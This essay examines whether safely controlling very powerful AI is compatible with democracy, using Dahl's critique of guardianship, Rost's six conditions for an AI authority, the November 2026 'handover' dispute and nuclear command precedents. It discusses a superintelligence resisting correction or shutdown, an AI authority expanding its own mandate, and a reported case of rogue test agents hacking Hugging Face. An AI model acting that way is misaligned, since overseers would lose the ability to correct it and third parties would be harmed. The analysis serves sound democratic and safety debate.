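# Does Safe Control of Very Powerful AI Require Governance Incompatible with Democracy?

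## What the question asks and what counts as democratic control

Very powerful AI is AI that matches or exceeds the best human experts in most fields, so that misuse or loss of control could do catastrophic harm. A society that has such systems has work to do on them. Someone must keep thieves away from them, test them, decide who may use them, watch how they behave and shut them down if they go wrong. Someone must also stop other people from building dangerous ones. Together these tasks make up safe control, and some writers doubt that a democracy can carry them out and stay a democracy. Political thinkers have had similar doubts about ships, cotton mills and nuclear weapons. Applied to AI, the argument runs:

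1. Very powerful AI is so dangerous that whoever has it must keep it under safe control.
2. Safe control needs certain arrangements: secrecy, central command, surveillance, and fast decisions by a few experts.
3. Those arrangements exclude democratic control.
4. A society must therefore give up the AI, the safety or the democracy.

The argument works only if premises 2 and 3 are about the same arrangements. Suppose safety requires guards and vetted staff around a data centre, but only a committee nobody can dismiss is incompatible with democracy. Then each premise is true of a different arrangement, and the conclusion doesn't follow. The two arrangements are easy to confuse because the word "control" covers both.

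Premise 1 rests on warnings from researchers and, more recently, admissions from companies. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio (2023) wrote in *AI and Catastrophic Risk* that superhuman AI could emerge within a few years and that nobody could yet guarantee control over it. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026), written for the campaign group ControlAI, reports that OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it could no longer rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the most dangerous rating in its own framework, in one of its models.

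Sceptics look at who benefits from such warnings. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that stories of AI as saviour or destroyer help to justify control by a few people. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, makes a similar charge against technology "prophets" who present themselves as the only people able to keep humanity safe from their creations. These stories could be true even if they benefit the people telling them, so this criticism does little to weaken premise 1. It gives a better reason to distrust premise 2, because the people who describe what safety needs are often the people who would be in charge.

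The arrangements in premise 2 have precedents in nuclear history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews work by researchers who look to the first years of the atomic age for lessons about AI. They consider early proposals that nations surrender nuclear technology to an international organisation, which would have a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities.

The usual support for premise 3 is a warning about power. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which argues against an American race to superintelligence, holds that such a system may be incompatible with democratic institutions, whose survival would then depend on the goodwill and competence of the few people in control. Bengio, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), called that prospect "a blatant contradiction with the very principle of democracy". Both warnings concern the power AI would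 give to those who hold it, but premise 3 requires that the measures that make AI safe themselves take power from the public. A government could escape every check while running its AI recklessly, in which case safety measures would not be the cause.

### Winner's two distinctions

The classic analysis of arguments of this type is *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (Winner 1980, reprinted in his 1986 book). The political theorist Langdon Winner asked whether some technologies bring a particular form of political life with them, and he began with very old claims that they do.

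In the *Republic*, Plato compares a state to a ship whose sailors fight over the helm although none of them has learned navigation. In the passage as The Daily Idea reprints it, the true pilot studies the seasons, the sky, the stars and the winds, and "must and will be the steerer, whether other people like or not". In Paul Shorey's translation in *Plato in Twelve Volumes* (1930), the sailors call him a star-gazer and a useless fellow. Plato argues that a state, like a ship, needs someone who knows how to steer.

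In *On Authority* (1872), Friedrich Engels argued against anarchists who wanted to abolish authority, using the machinery itself rather than an analogy. He pointed out that cotton passes through at least six operations to become thread, mostly in different rooms, and that one steam engine sets the pace for all of them. Everyone must therefore keep the same hours, even after a revolution has handed the mill to its workers. He also argued that on a ship in danger, lives depend on "the instantaneous and absolute obedience of all to the will of one".

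Engels showed that a mill needs discipline but left open who should set it. He defined authority as the imposition of another's will on ours, and he said that a majority vote among the mill workers is also authority by this definition. Winner notes that Marx expected the same machinery to eventually dissolve the factory hierarchy.

Winner's clearest case is the atom bomb. He argued that because the bomb is so lethal, it must be controlled by a rigid chain of command, closed to anything that might make its control unpredictable. He wrote that the bomb's internal social system "must be authoritarian; there is no other way", whatever kind of state owns it. He added that democracies have to keep the habits of that chain of command from spreading to the rest of public life.

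These cases suggest two distinctions. A technology may *require* a political arrangement, in the practical sense that a car requires wheels, or only be *strongly compatible* with one. Advocates of solar power, for instance, said it suited a decentralised democracy, without claiming that it required one. The arrangement may also be *internal*, concerning authority inside the organisation that runs the technology, or *external*, concerning authority over society at large.

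Sorted this way, much of the evidence people offer about AI supports something weaker than the strong claim. A company might let its three top executives decide alone when to release a model. That may suit the technology, but it is a choice, because a legislature could order a different procedure. Strict rules for the engineers who handle model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model) may well be a real requirement. But those rules bind people inside the organisation, and democracies already have armies and operating theatres that run on orders. AI may also make it easier for a government to watch its citizens. That is alarming and affects all of society, but it doesn't show that controlling AI safely requires repression.

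The strong claim is true only if safe control is impossible in practice while the public keeps its power to limit, review and reverse what the controllers do.

People have made claims of that strength before. Winner quotes the environmentalist Denis Hayes, who wrote in 1977 that safe reliance on nuclear power as the main source of energy "may be possible only in a totalitarian state". France has since drawn most of its electricity from reactors for decades and gone on holding free elections. Someone determined to defend Hayes could reply that the French reactors are not safe in his sense, but the example does show how much a claim of this kind has to establish. (The legal scholar Russell Ayres made a narrower and more careful prediction about plutonium and civil liberties.)

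Winner recognised that authority inside an organisation can affect politics outside it. He cited a study of American executives who had grown impatient with "one man one vote" and saw the firm as a model for the state. AI adds a further difficulty, because the managers of a frontier developer, meaning an organisation that trains the most capable models, may decide inside the company how much risk everybody else will run. A missile crew, by contrast, obeys orders without deciding when the country goes to war. An organisation's authority is therefore plainly internal only when it is carrying out a decision rather than making one.

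A technology's need for central authority can also change with circumstances. Winner observed that a ship at sea may need one captain, while a ship at the dock needs only a caretaker. For intractable technologies, he thought the decisive choice was whether to adopt them at all. A public could make that choice democratically even if everything afterward had to be run by command.

### Three modes, three conditions, two moments

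In November 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the AI developer Anthropic, wrote that "legitimate democratic processes" must govern AI. The journalist Garrison Lovely answered in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (2026) that nobody had voted for what such companies are building. To judge this exchange, we need to know what citizens must be able to do, and when. In *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* (2025), the political scientist Sterre van Buuren developed an account of democratic control over nuclear weapons that also applies well to AI. Her account is purely procedural, requiring that the people control the decisions, whatever ends they pursue.

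Citizens can exercise democratic control in three modes. In the representative mode, they elect people to decide for them and can vote them out, as when a legislature passes a licensing law for frontier AI developers and then faces the voters. In the pluralist mode, independent organisations such as unions and campaign groups try to influence decisions between elections through consultation, lobbying or protest. In the participatory mode, citizens take part directly, through referendums or citizens' assemblies. Van Buuren argues that citizens "must be able to vote, organize, or participate their way into mattering", but does not require all three modes at full strength.

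In the pluralist mode, an AI company's lobbyists use the same channels as a civil-liberties group and usually have more money. Van Buuren counts an organisation's influence as democratic only where it is somewhat proportional to the share of the population that the organisation represents.

All the modes of democratic control depend on political equality, free speech and enough public information. For AI, public information is likely to be the main problem, because a single secret can block every mode at once. Voters cannot judge a policy they don't know about, and campaigners and assemblies cannot debate it.

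The public can control a decision before or after officials make it. Prior agreement is public consent to the decision itself or to the rule that governs it. Consent to the rule matters more, because officials can then apply it at any hour. For example, a legislature can enact that any model that fails a given test must go offline, and leave officials to apply the test. Later accountability is the public's power to learn what officials did, judge it, punish those responsible and reverse the policy.

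If consent before a decision is weak, democratic control depends more on accountability afterwards, and vice versa. But some harms leave no chance for accountability afterwards. Van Buuren concluded that nuclear war may destroy the institutions that would hold anyone to account. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) lists possible "one-way doors" for AI, including runaway automation and autonomous agents that are not aligned, meaning that they do not reliably pursue what people intend. When a decision might lead to such an outcome, an inquiry afterwards is a poor substitute for consent beforehand.

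Safety also matters for democratic reasons. According to van Buuren, a democratic state owes its citizens the continued ability to govern themselves. A government that consulted everyone and then lost control of its AI would have failed in this democratic duty, even apart from the resulting deaths.

### Guardianship and delegation

An electorate cannot inspect a model's weights, so experts will do much of the work of safe control under any form of government. The question is on what terms they hold their authority.

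In *Las armas nucleares*, a lecture he gave in Chile, the political scientist Robert Dahl (1985) described guardianship as rule by an elite with superior training and virtue, who have the technical and moral knowledge to see the public good and the will to pursue it. Dahl traced the idea to Plato and Confucius, and found it again in Lenin's doctrine of the vanguard party. He thought nuclear weapons were the strongest modern case for guardianship, but rejected it even for them. Because a guardian's authority rests on merit rather than public consent, the public cannot take it back.

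When the public or its representatives delegate authority, they set its limits, review how it is used and can withdraw it. For example, a central bank sets interest rates under a mandate that the legislature wrote and can rewrite.

Engels saw no real difference between giving delegates authority and giving them only what his opponents called "a commission entrusted". He mocked his opponents for believing that they had changed things by changing their names. He is right about the middle of a storm, when the sailor obeys either way. But once the ship is in port, a crew that entrusted the commission can give it to someone else.

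For Dahl, a harder problem is that people may know too little to set the terms on which they lend authority. Foreign Policy In Focus' *Nuclear Weapons Are Not Only a Threat to Our Survival but Democracy* quotes a passage in which he wrote that, in that case, they have given their authority away, and a system that is democratic in form is "a de facto regime of guardianship". The public therefore needs more than a legal right to dismiss the experts. It must also be able to understand the limits it sets and find out whether the experts kept to them.

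Very powerful AI poses a problem that central banks do not. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, any group controlling superintelligence would be strong enough to insulate itself from political checks. Even if its authority were formally revocable, such a group might be able to ignore the revocation.

### Why access to AI is a separate matter

Companies often speak of "democratising AI" when they mean letting everyone use it. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) separates four uses of the phrase: wider use of AI, wider participation in developing it, wider sharing of its profits, and wider influence over its governance. Only the last is democratic control, and it can conflict with the others. A public may decide through a fair process to restrict access, as publics already do with some medicines and with hazardous laboratories. The paper gives the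 example of an AI tool for discovering drugs, which few people outside pharmaceutical research would gain much from using and which a malicious user could use to find new toxins. Everyone could still have the medicines if only licensed researchers could run the tool.

Power can also be spread widely without democratic control. A company that publishes its model weights does this, but if it made the decision alone, the public had no say. A later vote can do little to undo the release. Seger and colleagues report that when Meta limited the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, the weights leaked within about a week. A country that votes to prevent the release of a dangerous model may be exercising more democratic control than one where anybody can download it.

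### What safe control involves

The tasks of safe control strain democratic control in different ways.

| Task | What it involves | Main pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Securing | Keeping model weights and sensitive methods from thieves and spies | Secrecy |
| Testing | Finding out what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended | Expertise |
| Releasing | Deciding who may use a model, and with what limits | Concentration: a few people decide for everyone |
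| Monitoring | Watching for misuse and malfunction | Surveillance of users |
| Stopping | Restricting or shutting down a model before harm spreads | Speed |
| Preventing others | Finding and blocking dangerous projects elsewhere | Surveillance and concentration |

One pressure can produce another, as when secrecy concentrates control without anyone having to argue for concentration separately. In an earlier essay on atomic energy, which Arms Control Wonk (2016) excerpts, Dahl argued that institutionalised secrecy had concentrated control over momentous decisions in a few hands.

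But some of this work could strengthen democratic control. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* recommends safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use), third-party audits, incident reporting, tracking of computing power, and export controls. Audits and incident reports give outsiders knowledge that only the developer would otherwise have, and if some of it reaches the public, citizens can use it to hold the developer to account. The paper also calls for governance to move at "software speed", because AI spreads faster than nuclear technology did and treaties may be too slow to keep up.

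## The argument that experts, or an AI, should decide

Few people have the skills to test a powerful model or to judge how alarming the results are. It can seem to follow that these people should also decide what everyone does about the results. Philosophers since Plato have argued that wise and well-trained people should make decisions for everyone else. By November 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies were arguing in public about whether AI should do so.

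### The case for guardians

The pilot of Plato's ship stood for the philosopher. Dahl quotes a passage of the *Republic* in which Plato concluded that the best state would exist only when philosophers became kings, or kings acquired the spirit of philosophy.

According to *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026), the contemporary philosopher Jason Brennan argues that voters have proved incompetent and that this justifies restricting who takes part in politics. Philosophers call this alternative to democracy epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable. A state could, for instance, give extra votes to citizens who pass an examination, so that more competent citizens have more political power.

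The argument is less arrogant than it sounds, because voters lose almost nothing by voting carelessly, yet together they can ruin people who had no say, including children and foreigners. It is stronger for very powerful AI than it was for Plato's city. Most voters cannot find out whether a model can deceive its testers, a wrong answer could kill millions of people, and there may be no second attempt. A vote to overrule experts looks like passengers seizing the controls of an aircraft if the experts understand these systems far better than voters do and sincerely want to protect the public.

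Many of the people building AI doubt whether society is ready for it. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) wrote that it is "deeply unclear" whether our social and political systems are mature enough for the power they are about to receive. He did not call for guardians, but an argument for them could start from the same doubt.

Robert Dahl, the best-known critic of guardianship, treated it with respect. He said its defenders don't need to claim that rulers would be perfect, only that the scientists and officers in charge have enough knowledge and virtue by human standards, or that society could find and train people who do. He also refused to reject guardianship just because brutal regimes had used it as an excuse, since democratic ideas would fail an equally harsh test. His 1953 essay, excerpted by Arms Control Wonk, called it a plain fact, hardly open to debate, that democratic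 processes were not working effectively on atomic energy.

### Dahl's reply

Dahl set out his answer in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985), the book he condensed into his lecture in Chile. His larger book *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989) devotes one chapter to guardianship and the next to his critique of it. The earlier book is more useful here because it deals with the hardest case.

Dahl began with the questions nuclear specialists have to decide. May a country ever fight a nuclear war? May it threaten nuclear war to prevent it? When, if ever, may it use the weapons, and against which targets? At what point would it be better to surrender? America's Catholic bishops raised such questions in a 1983 pastoral letter. Many people attacked the letter, but according to Dahl even its severest critics accepted that nuclear policy requires moral as well as technical judgment.

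Technical knowledge helps with these questions only up to a point. In a war game that the German defence ministry ran in 1962, attacks on purely military targets killed a notional 10 to 15 million people. Specialists can produce an estimate like that, but their training doesn't equip them to judge what could justify so many deaths. Dahl saw no reason to think the small circle who made nuclear policy had any special moral ability. He suspected their work might even dull their moral sense, or that they would find the questions too disturbing to think about. He cited the defence analyst Paul Bracken, who knew of no study of how to end a war in Europe once it had started.

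A defender of guardianship can reply that real guardians would study ethics too. Dahl answered that no discipline combines moral understanding with technical knowledge of everything a government does. As a test, he proposed that anyone who claims to have mastered such a discipline write policies for a dozen fields and have specialists in each field examine the results.

Dahl then turned to the specialists' record in their own field. American planners put several independently aimed warheads on each missile, the Soviet Union did the same, and arms control became harder. By the time Dahl was writing, the Pentagon was suggesting that both sides go back to missiles with one warhead. As late as 1982, the warning centre of NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America, had no reliable emergency power supply. The official who looked after the president's briefcase of nuclear codes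 from the Johnson to the Carter administration later wrote that none of those presidents could have opened it himself.

These stories show that experts make mistakes, but not that voters would have done better. A voter could hardly have known about NORAD's power supply. The warhead story does support Dahl's view that experts often go wrong in their unstated assumptions about how the world works, where their training gives them no advantage. Many critics at the time predicted the Soviet response using common sense about how rivals behave. Outsiders can challenge such assumptions without technical training.

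His next argument is about risk, and he took it from experiments by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. People were asked to choose between two government programmes to fight an unusual flu that would otherwise kill 600 people. The first would save 200 people for certain. The second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Each would save 200 people on average (600 × 1/3 = 200), so the averages give no reason to prefer either. Most people chose the first. But when the same programmes were described by deaths, with 400 people dying for certain under the first and a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would under the second, most people preferred the gamble. Sophisticated respondents switched as often as naive ones.

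Dahl concluded that such problems have no single correct answer for an expert to know. In his nuclear example, one strategy offers a good chance of avoiding war indefinitely, but a war would kill nearly all Americans. A second strategy makes war more likely, but a war would kill about a quarter of them. If the probabilities of war are *p* and *q* respectively, the second strategy kills fewer people on average whenever *q* is less than 4*p*. An analyst could try to estimate both numbers, though Dahl thought that in practice people can only guess within a wide range. But someone may believe that the death of a whole nation is much more than four times as bad as the death of a quarter of it. That person may choose the second strategy even when *q* is greater than 4*p*, and no analyst can show that this is an error.

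Even a guardian who knew best might not act for the public. Officials with delegated authority can abuse it too, but Dahl said the only recourse against guardians is revolution. He cited Lord Acton's warning that power tends to corrupt and John Stuart Mill's view that people are safe from others only so far as they can protect themselves. He also looked at twentieth-century regimes that claimed to be the true guardians of the common good. Their rulers received distorted information from the people below them, and none of the regimes found a satisfactory way to choose and train guardians or to remove those who turned out badly.

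Finally, Dahl valued letting the public make mistakes because people learn from them. We let adults make bad choices in their own lives partly because they would never develop moral judgment otherwise, and he thought the same was true of a people governing itself. This is the weakest part of his case when applied to very powerful AI, since nobody learns from a mistake that kills everyone. But a guardian could also make such a mistake, and a guardian who answers to no one can hide the smaller failures that everybody might have learned from.

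In *The democracy and substantive justice*, Shaveko (2024) questioned the moral basis of universal suffrage and replied to Dahl that governing takes virtues and competences that some people inevitably have more of than others. That is surely true, but it doesn't establish who those people are, and Dahl argued that only the people themselves can say who belongs to such an elite. An examination for voters would need examiners, and whoever appointed them would have great power over every later election.

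David Estlund strengthens Dahl's case with an argument that also applies to AI. In Rost's account, Estlund calls it the "expert/boss fallacy" to infer a right to command from superior knowledge. A doctor may know exactly what you should eat but has no right to force you to eat it. The comparison is weaker when one person's choices endanger others, as with an infectious disease. Even then, a health officer's power to order a quarantine comes from the law, not from a medical degree.

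Hélène Landemore argues that democracy can also be the better way to find answers, because a group of people who think in different ways and deliberate together can do better than even very able individual experts. This seems more convincing for some decisions about AI than for others. A varied group might notice consequences of a release that a team of engineers would miss, but it is unlikely to find a flaw in a model's weights. Dahl proposed combining the two kinds of knowledge through assemblies of randomly chosen citizens who would study an issue with experts' help.

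### What AI experts know and what they stand to gain

The people with the best claim to be guardians of very powerful AI mostly work for the companies that build it. They know things that voters don't. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reports that leading companies are developing models that some employees consider too powerful ever to release. Dean Ball (2026), OpenAI's head of strategic futures, describes in *The Silent Consensus* how frontier systems found critical weaknesses in core parts of the internet in what some people called "Black October". Few people would want a referendum to decide which weaknesses to repair first.

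Part of this advantage comes from skill and part from working inside the company. A citizen who learned that engineers thought a model too dangerous to release could have an opinion on whether the company should keep it without understanding how it works. When voters don't know something because nobody has told them, their ignorance is a poor argument for ruling without them.

AI experts have also made errors like those in Dahl's examples. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), in July 2026 hundreds of rogue test agents from OpenAI hacked parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

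Experts' forecasts have changed a great deal. Rost cites a survey in which AI researchers' median date for an even chance of human-level AI ranged from the mid-2050s to the late 2060s, depending on how the question was worded. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, the median was 2047. Mills reports that by November 2026, breakthroughs in mathematics and reasoning had convinced insiders that superintelligence was imminent. Experts should change their minds when the evidence changes, but a public that had handed over its authority because of the earlier forecasts would have given it to people who were badly wrong about how much time was left. The effect of wording, which Dahl also found in the flu problem, is another problem for would-be guardians.

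Experts disagree most about what to do. *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026), an overview of the debate, describes a proposal by the researcher Boaz Barak to keep humans in charge by using AI to monitor other AI, which would require a cap on the speed of progress. Barak doesn't know a good way to set that cap. Mowshowitz thinks we should not build superintelligence, because every other plan would either hand control to AI or be at least as bad. Some of this disagreement is about facts, but the rest is about how much danger people should accept in exchange for cures and wealth, and machine-learning researchers have no more authority on that question than other citizens.

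Financial interest doesn't make an expert wrong, but it also makes it hard to trust that anyone in the AI industry has the disinterested virtue that guardianship needs. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 (BNN Bloomberg, *Anthropic chief says claims that he wants humans to ‘surrender’ to AI*, 2026). Six days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was in a public dispute with rivals about the future of humanity while the shares fell below their price on the day of the listing. In *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, Mills (2026) quotes him accusing those rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning". If he is right about them, the public has reason to be wary of what any AI executive, including Amodei, says about who should control AI.

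### Whether an AI could be the guardian

Much of Dahl's case against guardians rests on the limits of human experts, who have narrow knowledge, misjudge risks and are tempted by power. A superintelligent AI might have none of these faults. Rost, who directs an organisation that studies how to govern advanced AI, accepts that such a system might meet the knowledge requirements that Dahl thought no human could meet. Any remaining case against guardians would then have to hold even if the ruler really did know best.

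Rost imagined an arrangement in which a democracy formally delegates power to a superintelligent system and keeps every formal protection. A constitution gives the system authority in only one area, such as watching for threats to human survival or checking that states keep a treaty, and ordinary governments keep all their other powers. Human institutions can override, suspend, replace or dissolve the system, and they must renew its mandate at regular intervals. Rost also assumed that the system at least tries to do its job.

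He then applied six conditions, drawn mainly from political theory and AI safety research. He counted a failure as structural if it would persist no matter how people built the arrangement.

| Condition | What it demands | Rost's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens can follow and judge the reasons for decisions | Structural failure that calls for new political theory |
| Accountability | The authority is open, explains itself and faces sanctions | Fails now, but technical progress might help |
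| Corrigibility | Humans can correct the authority or shut it down | Unsolved, but technical progress might help |
| Non-domination | Citizens can effectively contest what the authority does | Structural failure that calls for new political theory |
| Subsidiarity | Power stays at the lowest level that can do the job | Structural failure that better institutions might fix |
| Resilience | Government survives if the authority fails | Structural failure that better institutions might fix |

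Subsidiarity fails because a system that does one job very well will tend to acquire others. Legislatures may give it new tasks one at a time, each by a proper vote. In a crisis it may exceed its mandate, succeed, and receive approval afterwards. Real problems also lack neat boundaries, so it can always find a connection between its own area and the next. Rost thinks independent courts might limit this expansion by enforcing the system's mandate. Resilience fails because everything depends on one system. Using several AIs that check one another might remedy this.

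Better institutions would not fix the problem of legitimacy. Rost explains this problem by distinguishing opacity from incomprehensibility. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, if they were warned of its limitations. COMPAS was opaque because its maker claimed trade secrecy, and a law could have required disclosure. A superintelligent system might be incomprehensible, reasoning in ways that no human could follow even with complete access. Its superiority might depend on such reasoning, so restricting it to arguments people understand could remove the advantage they wanted from it.

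The AI would still violate non-domination even if it never did anything wrong. The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that people are unfree whenever someone has uncontrolled power to interfere with them, even if they never use it, so a slave with a kind master is still unfree. By this standard, a kind superintelligence dominates people if their formal right to overrule it would not work in practice.

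Whether it would work depends on corrigibility, meaning that a system accepts correction and shutdown. A superintelligence may be able to resist both. People would then have to rely on its wanting to obey, which is the alignment problem again, or on restraints that no intelligence could defeat, which nobody has demonstrated for a system that capable. The remaining option is a system too weak to resist, which is outside what Rost set out to examine. He also leaves open the possibility that a very capable AI might conclude for itself that it governs better when people can correct it.

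Rost's most useful finding is that the conditions all depend on an overseer who can independently judge the decision-maker's work. An overseer needs that ability to follow the decision-maker's reasons, assess its results and contest its decisions. Overseers of human experts usually have it, so one check can fail while the others hold. A central bank, for example, may explain itself badly and still have to face legislators who can judge the inflation figures and replace its leaders. If nobody can follow an AI system, all the checks fail for the same reason.

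Suppose that three checks on a government each miss one serious abuse in ten. If they fail independently, one abuse in a thousand gets past all three (1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10). If they always fail together, one in ten does, so an abuse is a hundred times more likely to go uncaught, even with the same number of committees and hearings. AI monitors of the kind Barak wants could restore some independence, but only if they don't share the main system's faults and people can check the monitors.

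Rost anticipates the complaint that his test is rigged, because he took its standards from democratic theory and applied them to something no democratic theorist had in mind. He answers that existing institutions get mixed results on the same conditions. Central banks, for example, do fairly well on accountability, while emergency powers strain corrigibility. This shows that the test can tell good arrangements from bad ones, but it won't persuade someone who thinks that only results matter and who would ask why we need to understand how an AI prevents wars if it does so reliably.

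The philosopher Joseph Raz offers the best version of this reply. In his "service conception" of authority, an authority is legitimate when following its directions helps people act on the reasons that already apply to them better than relying on their own judgment would. They don't need to understand its reasoning if they can assess its record, as most of us do with a pharmacist. If a superintelligence had an excellent record, people could have good reason to follow it without understanding it.

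Rost considers this the most promising route to legitimacy for an AI authority, but he sees two obstacles. A powerful system changes the world so much that nobody can tell what would have happened without it. It can also predict and shape the measurements people will use to judge it.

The record itself is also weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters. Suppose that the risk of catastrophe is one in a thousand each year under one AI authority and one in a hundred under another. The first has about a 99 per cent chance of getting through ten years safely, and the second, though ten times as dangerous, has about a 90 per cent chance. Ten years without a catastrophe would hardly help anyone tell which was safer. Raz's argument therefore works better for frequent decisions whose results people can count, such as those of a driverless car, than for the rare and final decisions that make people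 want a guardian in the first place.

### The dispute of November 2026

In October 2026 Ball gave a lecture at Harvard about what he calls the AI industry's "silent consensus" that machines will take over from humans as the main force in society, including in companies and governments. According to The Harvard Crimson, he said people share this view because they think it inevitable, not because they think it good. He said he despised it, but conceded that if companies run by AI begin to beat human ones, many basic principles of liberalism "may well have to go out the window".

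In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) quotes a man who builds AI at one of the big companies and expects a hopefully benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. He told her that this was not his preferred outcome, but he saw no other option after superintelligence and thought it much better than everyone dying.

On 25 November Mills reported in Axios that Anthropic was the centre of this view. Her sources said some employees there had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. She cited an old company slide whose "vision for a better world" was a "utopia ruled by god in a box". She also cited Amodei, who had said in February that in life-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI, and had imagined in a 2024 essay an economy in which AI systems distribute resources. He had also said that in many cases humans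 would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Rivals had already publicly opposed this view without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang of Meta had written that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI had said earlier in November that he wanted people to have agency over the future.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Open Magazine's *Anthropic CEO Warns Against Human Surrender to AI, Backs Democratic Governance* reports his view that the case against autocrats applies equally to government by AI. According to Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, Amodei called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" but had a "mixed" view of letting AI drive a car, design a cancer drug or write software by itself. He added that people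 may need to limit how autonomously AI builds the next AI systems. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, agreed with him that rivals were relying on slogans.

Amodei's denial did not satisfy his critics. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) notes that he did not address his earlier remarks. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that readers can reasonably infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit. But Mowshowitz found the denial consistent with all of Amodei's public statements that he knew of, and doubted that the slide had received full company approval.

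Amodei's remarks about life-critical cases are compatible with his denial if he was talking about delegating tasks. A legislature that licenses driverless cars because they crash less often has delegated driving, and it can cancel the licences if crashes increase. An AI that sets the rules for everybody and that nobody can remove is a guardian. It too is trusted with people's lives, but the public can't reverse the decision to trust it.

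This line is harder to maintain in practice than to state. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, observes that the industry finds it increasingly difficult to separate the question of whether machines should govern people from the question of how much work and decision-making they should take over. Rost's account of how a mandate spreads explains why. A legislature could hand over medicine, then power grids, then the defence of its computer networks, with good evidence and a proper vote each time. It might eventually be unable to run any of them without the machines, so that cancelling the mandate would be legal but ruinous.

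The public also has reason to care what the builders think about a handover. Williams cites Ruxandra Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports one, with more support inside the companies, while the general public strongly opposes it. Even if the true share is much smaller, the people designing the controls may include many who expect or hope that humans will eventually stop using them.

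Mowshowitz thinks most AI companies know how unwelcome a handover would be and have nothing better to offer. He writes that they talk about doing something democratic and hope that people and wiser AIs will work it out later. If he is right that every route through superintelligence ends in a handover or something worse, voters have to use their authority before anyone builds it. Lovely similarly argues, on democratic grounds alone, that a legitimate process would start by asking the public whether to build such a technology at all.

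## How democracies have controlled nuclear weapons

The United States, Britain, France, India and Israel have all had nuclear weapons for decades and remained electoral democracies. Their experience is the best available test of whether a people can keep control of a technology that could destroy them. Citizens of these countries have had very little power over the weapons themselves, even though they could still vote governments out. Some of the limits on their power were necessary for safety, but many were choices their governments made.

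### Always and never

The political scientist Peter Feaver described the basic problem of operating nuclear weapons in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992). Leaders want the weapons always to fire when a proper authority orders it and never to fire otherwise. He called this the "always/never" dilemma, because most measures that serve one goal work against the other. A coded lock on a warhead stops a rogue officer, but it also stops a loyal one if everyone who knows the code is dead. Storing warheads apart from their missiles makes accidents less likely but quick retaliation harder. In Ablow's *An Interview with Elaine Scarry* (2019), the literary scholar Elaine Scarry noted that American weapons, unlike those of China and India, were already attached to their delivery systems.

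Scarry and van Buuren both report cases in which "never" nearly failed. Scarry cites an account that the bomb started to arm itself during the flight to Nagasaki. According to van Buuren, false alarms have nearly set off a nuclear war many times.

Feaver also distinguished two ways for civilians to manage the armed forces. Under assertive control, civilians keep the codes, or even the weapons, themselves, which makes unauthorised use less likely. Under delegative control, they trust officers with the ability to fire, which makes it more likely that the weapons will be fired when ordered. Neither protects against a bad order from someone authorised to give it. If an elected president orders a senseless attack through the proper procedure, a system that always fires on a valid order and never fires without one will carry it out.

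### Who can order a launch

In the United States, the president alone decides whether to use nuclear weapons. According to *Sen. Markey, Rep. Lieu Statement on President Trump Assuming Control* (2025), from Senator Markey's office, the president doesn't need approval from Congress or the Secretary of Defense and doesn't have to inform them. The legal scholar Jack Goldsmith writes in Executive Functions' *Trump, Iran, Nuclear Weapons* that the command system exists to verify that an order comes from the president and to carry it out quickly, and that it is "not designed to check unreasonable, irrational, or impulsive presidential commands".

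Many people stand between the president and the launch crew, and any of them could refuse. In 1974 the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, reportedly told commanders to check with him or Henry Kissinger before carrying out a launch order from Richard Nixon, though historians still dispute what happened. If the story is true, Schlesinger may have been prudent, but he was an unelected official secretly overriding an elected one.

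The other arrangements van Buuren describes are nearly as narrow. In France the president gives the order and two military officials verify it. In theory nobody can launch without the president, but in wartime it seems that authority can pass to an unelected *inconnu de province*, an "anonymous provincial" whose identity is secret. In Britain the prime minister decides, and missile submarines carry "letters of last resort", the prime minister's orders for the crew to open after a nuclear attack. Israel, which doesn't officially admit to having nuclear weapons, requires two people to authorise a launch. No legislature or court takes part in any of these decisions.

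A bill from Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu would change the American rule by forbidding spending on a nuclear first strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised the strike. The president could still act alone once the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had confirmed a nuclear attack on the United States or its allies. According to the findings in the bill text published by Markey's office, a first strike without a declaration of war would violate the Constitution.

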